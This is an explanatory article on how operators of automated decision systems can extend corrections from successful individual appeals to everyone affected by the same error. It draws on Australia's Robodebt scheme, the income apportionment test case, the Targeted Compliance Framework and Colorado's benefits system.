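# Propagating corrections from individual appeals to everyone harmed by an automated decision system

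## How one successful appeal can reveal an error made in thousands of decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about individual people, such as whether a family receives a benefit, a bank grants a loan, or a photograph stays on a social media platform. Its operator is the public body or company that uses it and is responsible for its decisions. Operators adopt these systems partly because the software treats every case in the same way. That consistency also means that a fault in the software recurs in every case it affects, so someone who successfully contests one decision may have found an error that the system also made in thousands of other people's cases. Most of those people never complain, and many never learn that anything went wrong. Propagating a correction means extending it from the person who won the appeal to everyone else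 harmed by the same error.

### Automated decisions and appeals

A system can count as automated even when an official signs the decision letter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, covers any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision, including software that only recommends an outcome or gathers the facts an official will rely on. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a US workshop on government AI, shows how little the official may add. If a lending rule admits only credit scores above 580 and the software gives an applicant exactly 580, the score determines the refusal even though a loan officer issues it.

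The software can be simple. One of the systems described in Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process* enrols children for free school lunches by matching lists of pupils against lists of families on benefits.

An appeal here means any contest of a decision by the person affected, whether through internal review, a tribunal case or a complaint to a platform. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes this from what computer scientists call recourse. A refused borrower who pays off a debt and applies again is using recourse and accepts that the refusal was right, whereas one who appeals maintains that it was wrong when the bank made it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise defines contesting as an attempt to change a past decision.

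### Why an appeal normally changes one decision

The reviewer has one person's file and must decide whether the decision about that person was right. That often doesn't require knowing why the system went wrong. For example, a claimant brings payslips, the reviewer recalculates the benefit, and the operator pays, but the rule that produced the wrong figure remains in use.

US courts decide how much procedure a person is due by a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the individual's interest, the risk of error and the value of an extra safeguard against the burden on the government. Citron argues that the test works badly for software because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit accumulates over all the wrong decisions that the logic produced. In a hypothetical case, an expert charges $50,000 to find out why a system refuses a certain kind of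 claim, and each claim is worth $1,000. The expense seems unreasonable in a hearing about one claimant, but across 20,000 claimants with the same problem it comes to $2.50 each. Citron adds that without such evidence, hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right.

Participants close to these systems said in the research for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of public sector AI, that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests and have less potential to bring about systemic change. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay in the online magazine Psyche, distinguishes two complaints that a right of appeal might cover: that the machine got a person's facts wrong, and that the machine itself works badly. It favours the second, and would leave it to compulsory audits or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits.

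An individual appeal is a poor remedy for an error that thousands of people share, but it can be a good way to alert the operator to the error, provided that someone there is watching for such signs. Landau and colleagues call challenges a valuable way to discover systemic errors, and advise agencies to monitor both the volume and the nature of the challenges they receive.

### Four sources of shared error

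A shared error is a single fault of law, data, code, model or procedure repeated across many decisions. It usually has one of four sources.

- Programmers write a wrong reading of the law into code. Colorado's benefits system, Citron reports, denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised.
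- The input data are bad. If an employer's payroll file records a year's pay as a single month's, every worker in the file looks too well off for a benefit.
- A model errs for some kinds of case. When an algorithm replaced cancelled school exams in the UK in 2020, thousands of pupils received lower grades than expected, especially at lower-performing schools, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Computer says no*.
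- The process omits a step that the law requires, such as notice to the person or a check by a human being. Australian software stopped job seekers' payments without anyone considering whether that was the appropriate response, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes.

Programmers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in that system between September 2004 and April 2007, including the Colorado rule, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in that time. Several of these sources of error lie outside any predictive model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* likewise observes that the source of a machine learning error can lie outside the model's internal logic. An explanation of how the model weighed a person's income will not reveal that the income figure was wrong, or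 that an official should have looked at the case and did not.

A one-off mistake affects only one file, as when an official types 5,200 for 2,500 or misreads a doctor's letter. Once the operator corrects that file, there is nothing more to find. To check whether an error is shared, the operator can remove the fault, run the system again, and see whether anyone else's result changes. Bad data can be a one-off mistake, such as a wrong birth date in one record, or a shared error, such as a faulty feed from another agency.

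Predictive models are a harder case because they get some people wrong even when they work as designed. Suppose a bank lends only where the probability of repayment is above 80%. An applicant at 75% is refused, although three in four such applicants would have repaid. By choosing that threshold, the bank accepted a certain number of wrong decisions, which Freiesleben and colleagues call inductive risk. They write the warranted decision as a yes when *p(x)* > *τ*, where *x* is the true facts about the person, *p(x)* is the true probability given those facts, and *τ* is the threshold. The actual decision uses an estimated probability and whatever facts the operator has on record. Differences between the warranted and actual decisions can come from a shared error, for instance where the model assigns 75% to a whole group whose true rate is 90%. A look-back, meaning an operator's search of its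 past decisions for instances of a shared error, can find that group, but it cannot identify which of the applicants correctly rated at 75% would have repaid.

### How little appeals correct by themselves

Suppose an operator makes 100,000 decisions, and 20,000 of them are wrong for the same reason. If 1% of the 20,000 people affected appeal, and 90% of those 200 appeals succeed, the operator corrects 180 decisions, or 0.9% of the wrong ones, and leaves the other 19,820 in place.

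The share of errors corrected through appeals is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, here 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. Better advocacy at the hearing barely helps, since winning every case would raise the share only to 1%. To correct half of the errors at the same success rate, about 56% of the people affected would have to appeal.

The operator may find the same numbers reassuring. Appeals have overturned 180 of its 100,000 decisions, or 0.18%, while the true error rate is 20%. Suppose 800 people whose decisions were sound also appeal and lose. The overall success rate of appeals is then 18%, and the operator will see the 90% rate for the faulty kind of case only if someone sorts the appeals by cause.

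Appeal rates vary a good deal. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts by computer, only a small fraction of debts reached a tribunal. Appeals are more common and better documented when American health insurers refuse to approve a treatment in advance. The health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials that year in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance mainly for older Americans. Insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 9.3% of all denials.

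The four-fifths reversal rate cannot be applied to denials that were not appealed, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and staff as well as software make these decisions. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. KFF notes that a high rate may mean the original request lacked paperwork. Federal reporting rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals or to break results down by service or reason, so an outsider cannot tell whether the reversed denials had a common cause.

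The people who appeal are also an unrepresentative group. Psyche expects people with more money and education to be more likely to appeal, so uncorrected errors accumulate among people who have less of both. Landau and colleagues list the obstacles for people on low incomes: they can't afford a lawyer, there are too few free ones, the forms are confusing, and appealing takes hours away from work or from someone who needs care. Others lack the information they need to make a case. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes five ways a right to contest can fail, including when the person receives no reason for the decision, when they receive a reason but no evidence to test it with, and when an appeal exists but nobody has defined what would count as winning.

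People who gained from an error have no reason to appeal. Colorado's system, for example, also gave food stamps to students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. The affected population, meaning everyone whose decision contained the same error, therefore includes people whom complaint counts miss. An operator has to decide what to do about them too.

### Stopping the error does not correct the past

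A repaired system makes sound decisions from the day of the repair, but the old ones remain unchanged unless somebody goes back and corrects them.

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment payments can lose them for repeatedly missing appointments or other required tasks. Until April 2022, the law said that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which required an official to consider whether the penalty suited the circumstances. Nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse. Quality checks missed the problem because both agencies assumed that their practice matched the law. Outside lawyers raised it in September 2023 while advising on something else.

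The employment department paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. By then the system had unlawfully cut off 964 people, each of whom lost four weeks of income. The pause did not repay any of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the agencies had repaid 604 of them by 1 December 2025. The Ombudsman found the remedy neither fair nor reasonable because it left job seekers to find old records to support further claims over the government's error. The government then announced A$44 million for the system. The Point (2026) reported that most of the money would pay for human decision-makers in future cases and some would go to compensation.

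Like a successful appeal, a change in the law can leave past decisions unresolved. New rules on how Australian agencies calculate benefits from earnings took effect in December 2020. Three years later, the Ombudsman was still examining how the agencies were dealing with calculations made under the old rules (Anderson, 2023, *Accountability in Action*).

### The stages of a full correction

An operator has to do seven things to correct a shared error for everyone, and readers can check the cases in later sections against them.

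1. Notice the pattern: someone sees that separate appeals, complaints or audit findings have a common feature.
2. Diagnose the cause: the operator traces the pattern to a particular rule, data source, model or missing step.
3. Stop the harm: the operator ceases to make decisions with the fault in them and suspends enforcement of those it has already made.
4. Find the affected population: the operator carries out a look-back, using decision records, which are the stored inputs, rule or model version and output that show how it reached each decision.
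5. Correct the decisions: the operator reverses or recalculates them, either for a whole class at once or case by case.
6. Repair the consequences: the operator refunds money and cancels debts, and the responsible bodies clear any convictions and credit records that followed from the error.
7. Report the result: the operator publishes how many people it found, how many decisions it corrected and how many remain.

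These steps need not happen in a fixed order, and the operator should often stop the harm before it finishes diagnosing the error. Australia's employment department took almost ten months to begin the pause after the lawyers' warning, and spent much of that time waiting for legal advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that draft advice in March 2024 had already given the department enough to act on. The pause covered only one legal provision, and the system wrongly cancelled payments to another 45 people under a different one. In Colorado, a newspaper reported in May 2005 that the benefits system was mishandling Medicaid for cancer patients, but the income limits were not corrected until March 2007. Each month of delay also adds people whom the operator will have to find and repay.

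## Robodebt in Australia: tribunal rulings that changed nothing for others

Robodebt was a debt recovery programme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2020. Software compared the earnings that people on benefits had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match, the software could raise a debt without an official examining the case. The usual method of calculating these debts was unlawful. From 2016, some people won appeals on that ground, but the government kept using the method on other people until November 2019.

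The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and handled appeals, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined both. According to a government summary of its report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released under freedom of information law, Social Services had legal advice in 2014 that bore directly on the scheme and failed to pass it promptly to Human Services. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

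### Income averaging

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers and covered longer periods, often a whole year. To compare the two, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging.

For example, a person might earn $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and live on benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no earnings. The employer reports $13,000 for the year, and averaging that over 26 fortnights gives $500 for each one.

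| | Fortnights 1–13: in work, no benefit | Fortnights 14–26: on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 |

Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, a simplification of the real rules. Averaged earnings of $500 would then reduce it by $175 a fortnight, and over 13 fortnights the software would calculate an overpayment of $2,275. The scheme usually added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the demand to $2,502.50, although the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates the person's earnings in the first half of the year, but that doesn't offset the debt because they drew no benefit then.

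The method gives the right answer when earnings are steady. Had the employer reported that the job lasted 13 fortnights, the software would have assigned $1,000 to each and found no debt. The method fails when the reported period is longer than the real one, or when earnings rise and fall within it, as they do for many casual workers. It also suits students poorly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, notes on the website Austaxpolicy.

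The software averaged a person's income if they did not respond to a letter about the mismatch or could not explain it to the department's satisfaction. It also averaged their income if they agreed with the employer's figure, according to the passages of the Commission's report reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Someone could therefore trigger the false calculation by confirming a correct annual total. People who wanted to dispute the calculation had to find evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier.

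Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and could require employers to supply records. The first phase of Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. Its pilot had already suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

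### Carney's decision of March 2017

A person who disputed a debt first had to ask for an internal review, and could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could remake government decisions. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who was then the tribunal's president, describes its procedure. Welfare cases began in a first tier, which sat in private with only the applicant present and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a fresh review in the second tier, where both had to take part and the tribunal usually published the result.

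In early 2017 one of these first-tier cases came before Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member. Carney used a statutory power to require written submissions from the government on particular questions of law, and invited it to the hearing. The government did not attend, and its submissions left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

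Carney set the debt aside on 8 March 2017, reasoning that the total an employer reports to the tax office is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight. An average of that total could therefore neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law. This reasoning did not depend on the applicant's particular circumstances. Carney also told Human Services to redo the calculation without averaging, using fortnightly salary records that it had the legal power to obtain.

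This was an unusually complete diagnosis of a shared error. The scheme was already large by then, and the Australian Government's *Government Response* to the Commission counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 in its online phase alone. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Carney made four more rulings to the same effect that year and that all of them remained unpublished.

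### How the government contained the rulings

People who won at the first tier had no reason to appeal, so the issue could reach the second tier only if the government or someone who had lost appealed. The government never carried an appeal through. After a loss, a Human Services lawyer would advise in writing on whether to contest the ruling. In Carney's March case, the lawyer found no error of law and a second lawyer agreed. Kyrou reports that the lawyers reviewing other adverse rulings reached the same conclusion. The department thus treated the rulings as legally sound while continuing to do what the tribunal had ruled it could not do.

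After the tribunal ruled against income averaging again on 4 May 2018, an adviser recommended against challenging the decision because a challenge would put the method "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the scheme's whole approach. Social Services did begin an appeal, but discontinued it.

The government also said it had not appealed because an appeal would have put someone who had just won through a second hearing. The Commission was sceptical, and added that even a sincere worry about this had to be weighed against the possibility that the whole programme was illegal, which Human Services seemed to have disregarded.

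Human Services did not tell tribunal members in later cases about the earlier rulings, or that it had chosen not to contest them. It should have, because Australian government bodies must act as "model litigants", which includes giving the tribunal relevant information even when it hurts their case. So each new member had to work out the legal question from scratch, usually with an unrepresented applicant and no one arguing the other side. The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees the government's legal work, should also have received reports of these cases but got none. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, apparently without knowing that the rulings existed.

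Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the Human Services branch that dealt with appeals, sent summaries of the tribunal's decisions to the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in April and May 2017. The May version mentioned Carney's ruling and recorded that there were no grounds for appeal. Yet Bundy told the Royal Commission that she had never read the ruling itself (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). She also accepted that declining to appeal amounted to admitting the decision was correct. Musolino accepted that she had failed to set up any system for monitoring legal issues arising from tribunal cases.

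Kyrou reports the Commission's finding that the Secretary, who heads the department, was not told of the adverse rulings and so could not take them into account, as the law required. The speech treats the two departments as one, but the finding seems to concern Social Services, which the Commission told to set up a system for bringing significant decisions to its secretary's attention. The secretary of Human Services did see at least one ruling. In February 2018 Musolino mentioned a Carney decision to Renée Leon, who had recently taken over that role. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" and requested a copy. Musolino sent it and advised that the department had made no error, since it had relied on the information it had at the time. The Commission considered it reasonable for a new secretary to accept that advice from her chief counsel. The ruling reached the head of the department but had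 no effect, because Musolino had her own reasons not to reopen the question.

### The rulings that accepted averaging

Tribunal members disagreed about averaging. Kyrou counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned its legal basis and about 114 that accepted it as appropriate in the circumstances, so 79% of the decisions that dealt with averaging went against it. The 431 include every decision in which the tribunal did not trust the government's calculation because all or part of it rested on averaging, but only some held the debts unlawful, as Carney did. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister gave the Commission's similar count as 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the averaging of all or part of a debt.

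Human Services relied on the other 21%. Because some members accepted averaging, it considered itself free to reject the reasoning of those who did not and to keep using averaging. This is called non-acquiescence, which means that an agency obeys a ruling in the case decided but ignores its reasoning in all others.

The government should have tried to get a higher body to settle the conflict between tribunal decisions on averaging, but it avoided doing so. Until such a ruling, an agency has to follow one line of decisions or the other, because one tribunal member's decision does not bind the next. It might also honestly believe that the adverse rulings are wrong. But the government's silence about those rulings helped preserve the disagreement it relied on, because members who accepted averaging did not hear how many colleagues had rejected it. Applicants who lost could have gone to the second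 tier themselves, but they had no way to find out that others had won on the same argument.

Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first class action settlement, made a similar point in a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). He wrote that the government could have avoided much of the hardship if it had either "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed to a court for a final answer.

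It is harder to say how far this was a deliberate strategy and how far it was neglect. The May 2018 advice shows that at least one lawyer clearly saw the danger of publicity. But the Commission found that neither department had any system for reviewing tribunal decisions, following the legal principles that emerged from them or raising important cases with senior staff. Their procedure dealt with one case at a time. The same Ombudsman investigation, which looked at four agencies after the scheme had ended, found similar habits beyond Robodebt. Agencies sometimes left tribunal decisions to fairly junior lawyers and treated each as relevant only to its own case.

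### One decision in 2,000

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) puts the scale of the scheme at 794,000 debts raised against 526,000 people. He estimates that about one faulty decision in 2,000 (0.05%) reached external review at the tribunal.

Carney's estimate of one in 2,000 is approximate. It would mean 397 of the 794,000 debts, slightly fewer than the 431 adverse decisions alone. Adding the 114 favourable decisions gives 545, or about one debt in 1,460. If each decision concerned a different person, the rate is about one person in 970. On any of these counts, the tribunal saw about 0.1% of the debts or people affected, or less. The 1% appeal rate of the hypothetical operator in the previous section was about twenty times Carney's figure.

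The tribunal was also unlikely to notice a surge in cases because, according to Carney, averaging disputes made up about 1% of its first-tier social security work.

Even this much was hard to establish, because Human Services had not tagged Robodebt cases in its files and could not list those that had gone to the tribunal. For the Royal Commission, staff had to search the relevant debt files by hand for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings among people whose pay would normally vary, which suggested that someone had entered an average. Carney says the search consumed vast departmental resources, and it was not feasible to repeat it for internal reviews. Nobody knows, therefore, how many people asked for an internal review, how many gave up after losing one, or how many debts the department quietly corrected at that stage. With a simple marker in each decision record, the department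 could have had those numbers while the scheme was running.

### How two court cases ended averaging

Unlike a first-tier ruling, a Federal Court judgment could not be kept quiet. On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review the debt Human Services had raised against her. Five days later the department recalculated it. In March the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law practice, gave draft advice that her challenge to averaging had good prospects and that the department should seek senior counsel's opinion on the whole scheme. The department took five months to prepare and deliver its request for that opinion.

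Meanwhile, the Commission found that the government's approach to the litigation was to avoid a judicial decision on the central question. The government took similar steps when Deanna Amato began a second case in June 2019. Settling with a single claimant is often sensible and may give that person everything they want, but here it would also have left the legal question unanswered for everyone else, as the absence of appeals from the tribunal had done.

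The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, delivered an opinion on 24 September 2019 that made averaging impossible to defend. The opinion reached the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, on 29 October and Social Services on 7 November. In October another barrister advised that there was no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 8 November Robert instructed Leon to stop basing debts, wholly or partly, on the employers' data. Amato's lawyers filed their submissions three days later (Victoria Legal Aid, *Deanna Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, 2019, cover page). The government publicly announced on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, two years and eight months after Carney's March 2017 ruling.

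On 27 November the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared Amato's debt unlawful because the decision-maker had no evidence that could support the conclusion that she owed it. Carney had said much the same about another person's debt in 2017. The court's orders concerned only Amato, but they were public, they came from a court, and the government had conceded the point on which several hundred thousand other debts depended.

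The government had earlier opportunities to get that far without a lawsuit. The law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice on the lawfulness of averaging in August 2018. Officials paid for the draft but never had it finalised, and the scheme kept raising debts for more than a year. Money may explain some of the reluctance, since the government had budgeted for $4.772 billion in savings from the scheme. The Commission put the actual savings at about $406 million and the costs at about $971 million, including the costs of suspending and unwinding the scheme.

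### Refunds without an application

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people. They did not need to apply, have appealed earlier, or prove their actual earnings.

This reversal was automatic, meaning that the operator undid the decisions without waiting for applications. It was also categorical, meaning that the operator undid every decision in a defined class without examining each one. The department identified the people by how it had calculated their debts, so it could rely on its own files, and claimants did not need payslips they might have lost years before. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, and the government gave up the averaged debts against them as well. To separate them from the others, it would have needed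 to collect fortnightly pay records for each case, which averaging had allowed it to avoid.

The Commission reported that $1.751 billion in debts was written off. Carney treats this as the total of money repaid and debts cancelled. That would also explain why 526,000 people had debts but only 381,000 received refunds, since people who had paid nothing were owed no refund.

The programme covered debts raised under the scheme from July 2015, but officials had sometimes used averaging before then. Under a later staff instruction, quoted in a freedom of information request on the website Right to Know, staff who are reviewing a debt for another reason must check it for averaging. They must escalate the case if the debt came from the scheme or if an official used averaging on it before 1 July 2015. The older debts seem to be found only through these reviews.

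Refunds also did not compensate people for harm beyond the lost money. Human Services had taken tax refunds from people who owed nothing, sent debt collectors after them and withheld part of their current benefits. Many described lasting distress at being accused, and the Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after Human Services pursued them under the scheme. Compensation for this harm took two rounds of litigation.

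### Compensation for people who registered

A class action, in which one case covers many people with the same complaint, began on the day the government announced the end of averaging. The parties settled in November 2020, on the day set for trial, for $112 million on top of the refunds. The Royal Commission later uncovered much more about what officials had known, and members of the class appealed against the settlement as inadequate. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, and the Federal Court approved this settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) calls it the country's largest class action settlement and puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

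The new settlement money is for about 125,000 registered claimants, just under a quarter of the 526,000 people Carney counted as having debts. The comparison is rough because the settlement may define who qualifies differently. Still, the refunds reached about three times as many people, and the government found them itself. An even split would give each claimant $3,800 before any deductions, but actual amounts will differ because the distribution scheme provides for both fixed and individually assessed payments.

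Obstacles to payment remained after approval. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported on 28 August that the litigation funder was appealing over its own share. Under the benefit rules, a compensation payment could also count as income and reduce the recipient's benefits. The government promised legislation to exempt the payments from income tests and from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed the bill on 17 September 2026 and that it received royal assent the next day. It remains unclear whether any claimant has been paid.

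## Australia's income apportionment debts: a tribunal's duty to report and small payments on application

People contesting Robodebt debts won hundreds of cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but this changed nothing for those who had not appealed. Australia's *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* replaced that tribunal with one that must report errors that recur across its cases. For about thirty years, officials in the same welfare system had spread people's pay across benefit fortnights in a way the law did not allow. This practice, known as income apportionment, was the first error to test the new duty. It may have affected more than five times as many people as Robodebt, although the mistake in each debt was often small.

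### The new tribunal's powers

The Act requires the tribunal's President to inform ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, of "systemic issues" in the tribunal's caseload, but does not define the term. Kyrou (2026), in *Identifying and notifying systemic issues*, takes the term to mean an issue that is common to several decisions, harms the people concerned, and arises because an agency keeps applying the same policy, procedure or reading of the law. Kyrou led the old tribunal and is now President of the new one.

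The tribunal finishes more than 65,000 cases a year, so the President relies on others to notice patterns. The senior members who lead each area of its work must look for systemic issues, and a protocol invites all members and staff to report them. The protocol's examples include an agency that regularly misapplies the law and one that regularly disobeys tribunal orders. Before issuing a notice, Kyrou asks the head of the agency for comments. After a notice, the agency or its minister has three months to tell the Council what it has done or proposes to do. Kyrou mentions no deadline for correcting the error.

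The Council can then hold an inquiry, but it doesn't have to. Any report it produces must go before Parliament. An earlier version of the Council lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt was starting. The Ombudsman and the tribunal's President, Kyrou, are members, though Kyrou leaves the room when the Council discusses one of his notices.

Three other changes deal with the ways in which the government had contained the Robodebt rulings. Kyrou described them while the Act was still a bill:

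- The President can send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, at least one of them the President or a deputy president. The agency has to take part. Members who are not judges must consider the panel's decision in similar cases, though it does not bind them.
- The tribunal can order an agency to attend an ordinary hearing, which Carney could not do in 2017.
- The tribunal must publish a decision if the President considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy or administration.

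Kyrou thinks that with these powers the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. An agency could still avoid a panel ruling by settling with the applicant, as the government tried to do in the Robodebt court cases. Kyrou responds that the President could alert ministers and the Council at the same time, so the legal problem would become known even if the case settled. None of the powers he describes would let the tribunal reopen the decisions of people who had not appealed, so that would still depend on the agency.

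### How income apportionment worked

Until December 2020, the law counted income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Pay periods often did not match benefit fortnights. A shop might pay its staff for each week from Monday to Sunday, for example, while a worker's benefit fortnight began on a Thursday. If the payslip did not show which days the person had worked, officials divided the pay evenly over the pay period and gave each benefit fortnight its share:

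*income counted in a benefit fortnight = pay × (days of the pay period that fall in that fortnight ÷ days in the pay period)*

The law allowed officials to spread income within a single benefit fortnight but not across two or more.

Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, a briefing from Australia's Parliamentary Library, gives the example of a casual worker on JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit, whose three pay fortnights overlap two benefit fortnights. The worker's reported earnings produce a total benefit of $526.50, whereas apportioned earnings produce $463.80. An official reviewing the case would therefore calculate an overpayment of $62.70, even if the worker had reported everything correctly.

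Apportionment could also work in the person's favour. Under the simplified rule from the Robodebt example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. Suppose a worker earns $400, all in the first of two benefit fortnights. The benefit should fall by $125. If an official splits the pay equally between the fortnights, the benefit falls by only $25 in each, which is $75 too little in total. If the pay is instead $1,500 and the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, the worker should lose the whole benefit in the first fortnight and none in the second. Apportionment puts $750 in each fortnight, which reduces the benefit by $300 twice, so the worker appears to owe $100 too much.

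Robodebt spread an annual total from the tax office over as many as 26 fortnights, while apportionment usually spread a single payslip over neighbouring ones. This kept the income close to the right dates, so most of the errors were smaller. According to Klapdor, staff probably also used apportionment within Robodebt when the people being pursued sent in payslips. The Robodebt refunds covered debts based on averaged tax data, so they did not reach these people.

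The Department of Social Services traced apportionment back to at least 1991 but could not work out when or why it had begun. The department and Services Australia, which succeeded the Department of Human Services, learned of the problem from questions at a Senate hearing in October 2020 and several tribunal decisions in early 2021. They paused some reviews in July 2021. The public did not learn that the practice was unlawful until August 2023, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a statement about it.

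### A test case on how to recalculate

Both agencies accepted that apportionment had been unlawful, but they needed a lawful method to replace it. Many old payslips showed when an employer had paid someone but not when the person had done the work.

The tribunal tried to settle the question through the case of Matthew Chaplin, who had received youth allowance in 2014 and 2015 while working casually at a grocery store. Chaplin had mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. In 2020 an official calculated that he owed $911.98. The tribunal set that decision aside in January 2024, and the department asked for a second review, which both sides agreed to treat as a test case. The tribunal's ruling is known as FTXB, the pseudonym it gave Chaplin.

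Kyrou (2024), in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, sets out the competing readings of "first earned, derived or received". The department argued that if the evidence showed only when Chaplin had received some income, officials should count it in that fortnight. Chaplin argued that if he had earned the income earlier, but nobody could establish the fortnight, officials could not count it at all. His reading would have reduced or wiped out many debts based on vague payslips.

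On 28 August 2024 the tribunal rejected both readings. It held that income such as wages counted in the fortnight when the person first became legally entitled to it. On this basis Chaplin owed $806.16, the same amount the department had calculated under its own reading. Apportionment had inflated his debt by $105.82, or about 13%.

Chaplin appealed to the Federal Court, and the department asked the court to uphold the result on the basis of the department's own reading of the law. The department paused most of the other cases. But if someone had a compelling reason to want a decision before the appeal was over, Services Australia would make one using the department's reading, which the tribunal had just ruled the law did not permit. The head of the department announced this in October 2024 and said he remained "confident" in that interpretation, according to a statement by the Department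 of Social Services.

This was non-acquiescence, but much more open than under Robodebt. The department told people about the court case and warned them that their debts might change. In a notice of 16 December 2024, Kyrou praised the department's good faith and cooperation, and raised with the Council the general question of whether an agency should apply the tribunal's interpretation in later cases until it is overturned.

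### The Council's response and the court rulings

The Administrative Review Council considered the replies from the ministers and the department and decided against an inquiry (*Meeting of ARC 31 March 2025*, 2025). In May it chose to write guidance instead.

On 15 July 2025 the Full Court of the Federal Court rejected the tribunal's FTXB interpretation and accepted the department's, by two judges to one according to Chaplin's submissions to the High Court of Australia (2026). The High Court unanimously dismissed Chaplin's further appeal on 17 June 2026, as the department's secretary reported in Lye (2026), *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*. Officials must count income in the earliest fortnight in which they can be satisfied that the person earned, derived or received it, according to Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules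 in youth allowance debt case* (2026). The judgment did not make apportionment lawful. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), published five days later, still describes it as a practice that the legislation had not authorised and that produced many unlawful debts.

If the department had recalculated all its paused cases under the FTXB ruling, it would have used an interpretation that lasted less than eleven months. The amounts would not always have changed, as Chaplin's own case shows, but where they did, some people would have received a second correction that reversed part of the first. If a higher court overturns a ruling after an operator has paid a refund because of it, the operator has to absorb the cost or demand the money back from someone who has already been through one wrong decision.

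Waiting also had drawbacks. As of November 2024, the agencies had paused debt recovery for 100,360 people and reviews or appeals for 11,451. Some of those reviews had been on hold since 2021. Pausing recovery protects people who still owe money but doesn't help those who have already paid.

The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) appeared six days after the High Court's judgment and 18 months after Kyrou's notice. It tells agencies that they must apply a tribunal's or court's reading of the law to other people's cases. An agency that disagrees can appeal, ask for a stay (a suspension of the decision), or pause the affected cases. Otherwise, the Council expects it to follow the ruling. The Council also mentions another agency that had publicly refused to follow a court's interpretation until it won on appeal,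 so the practice was not confined to welfare debts.

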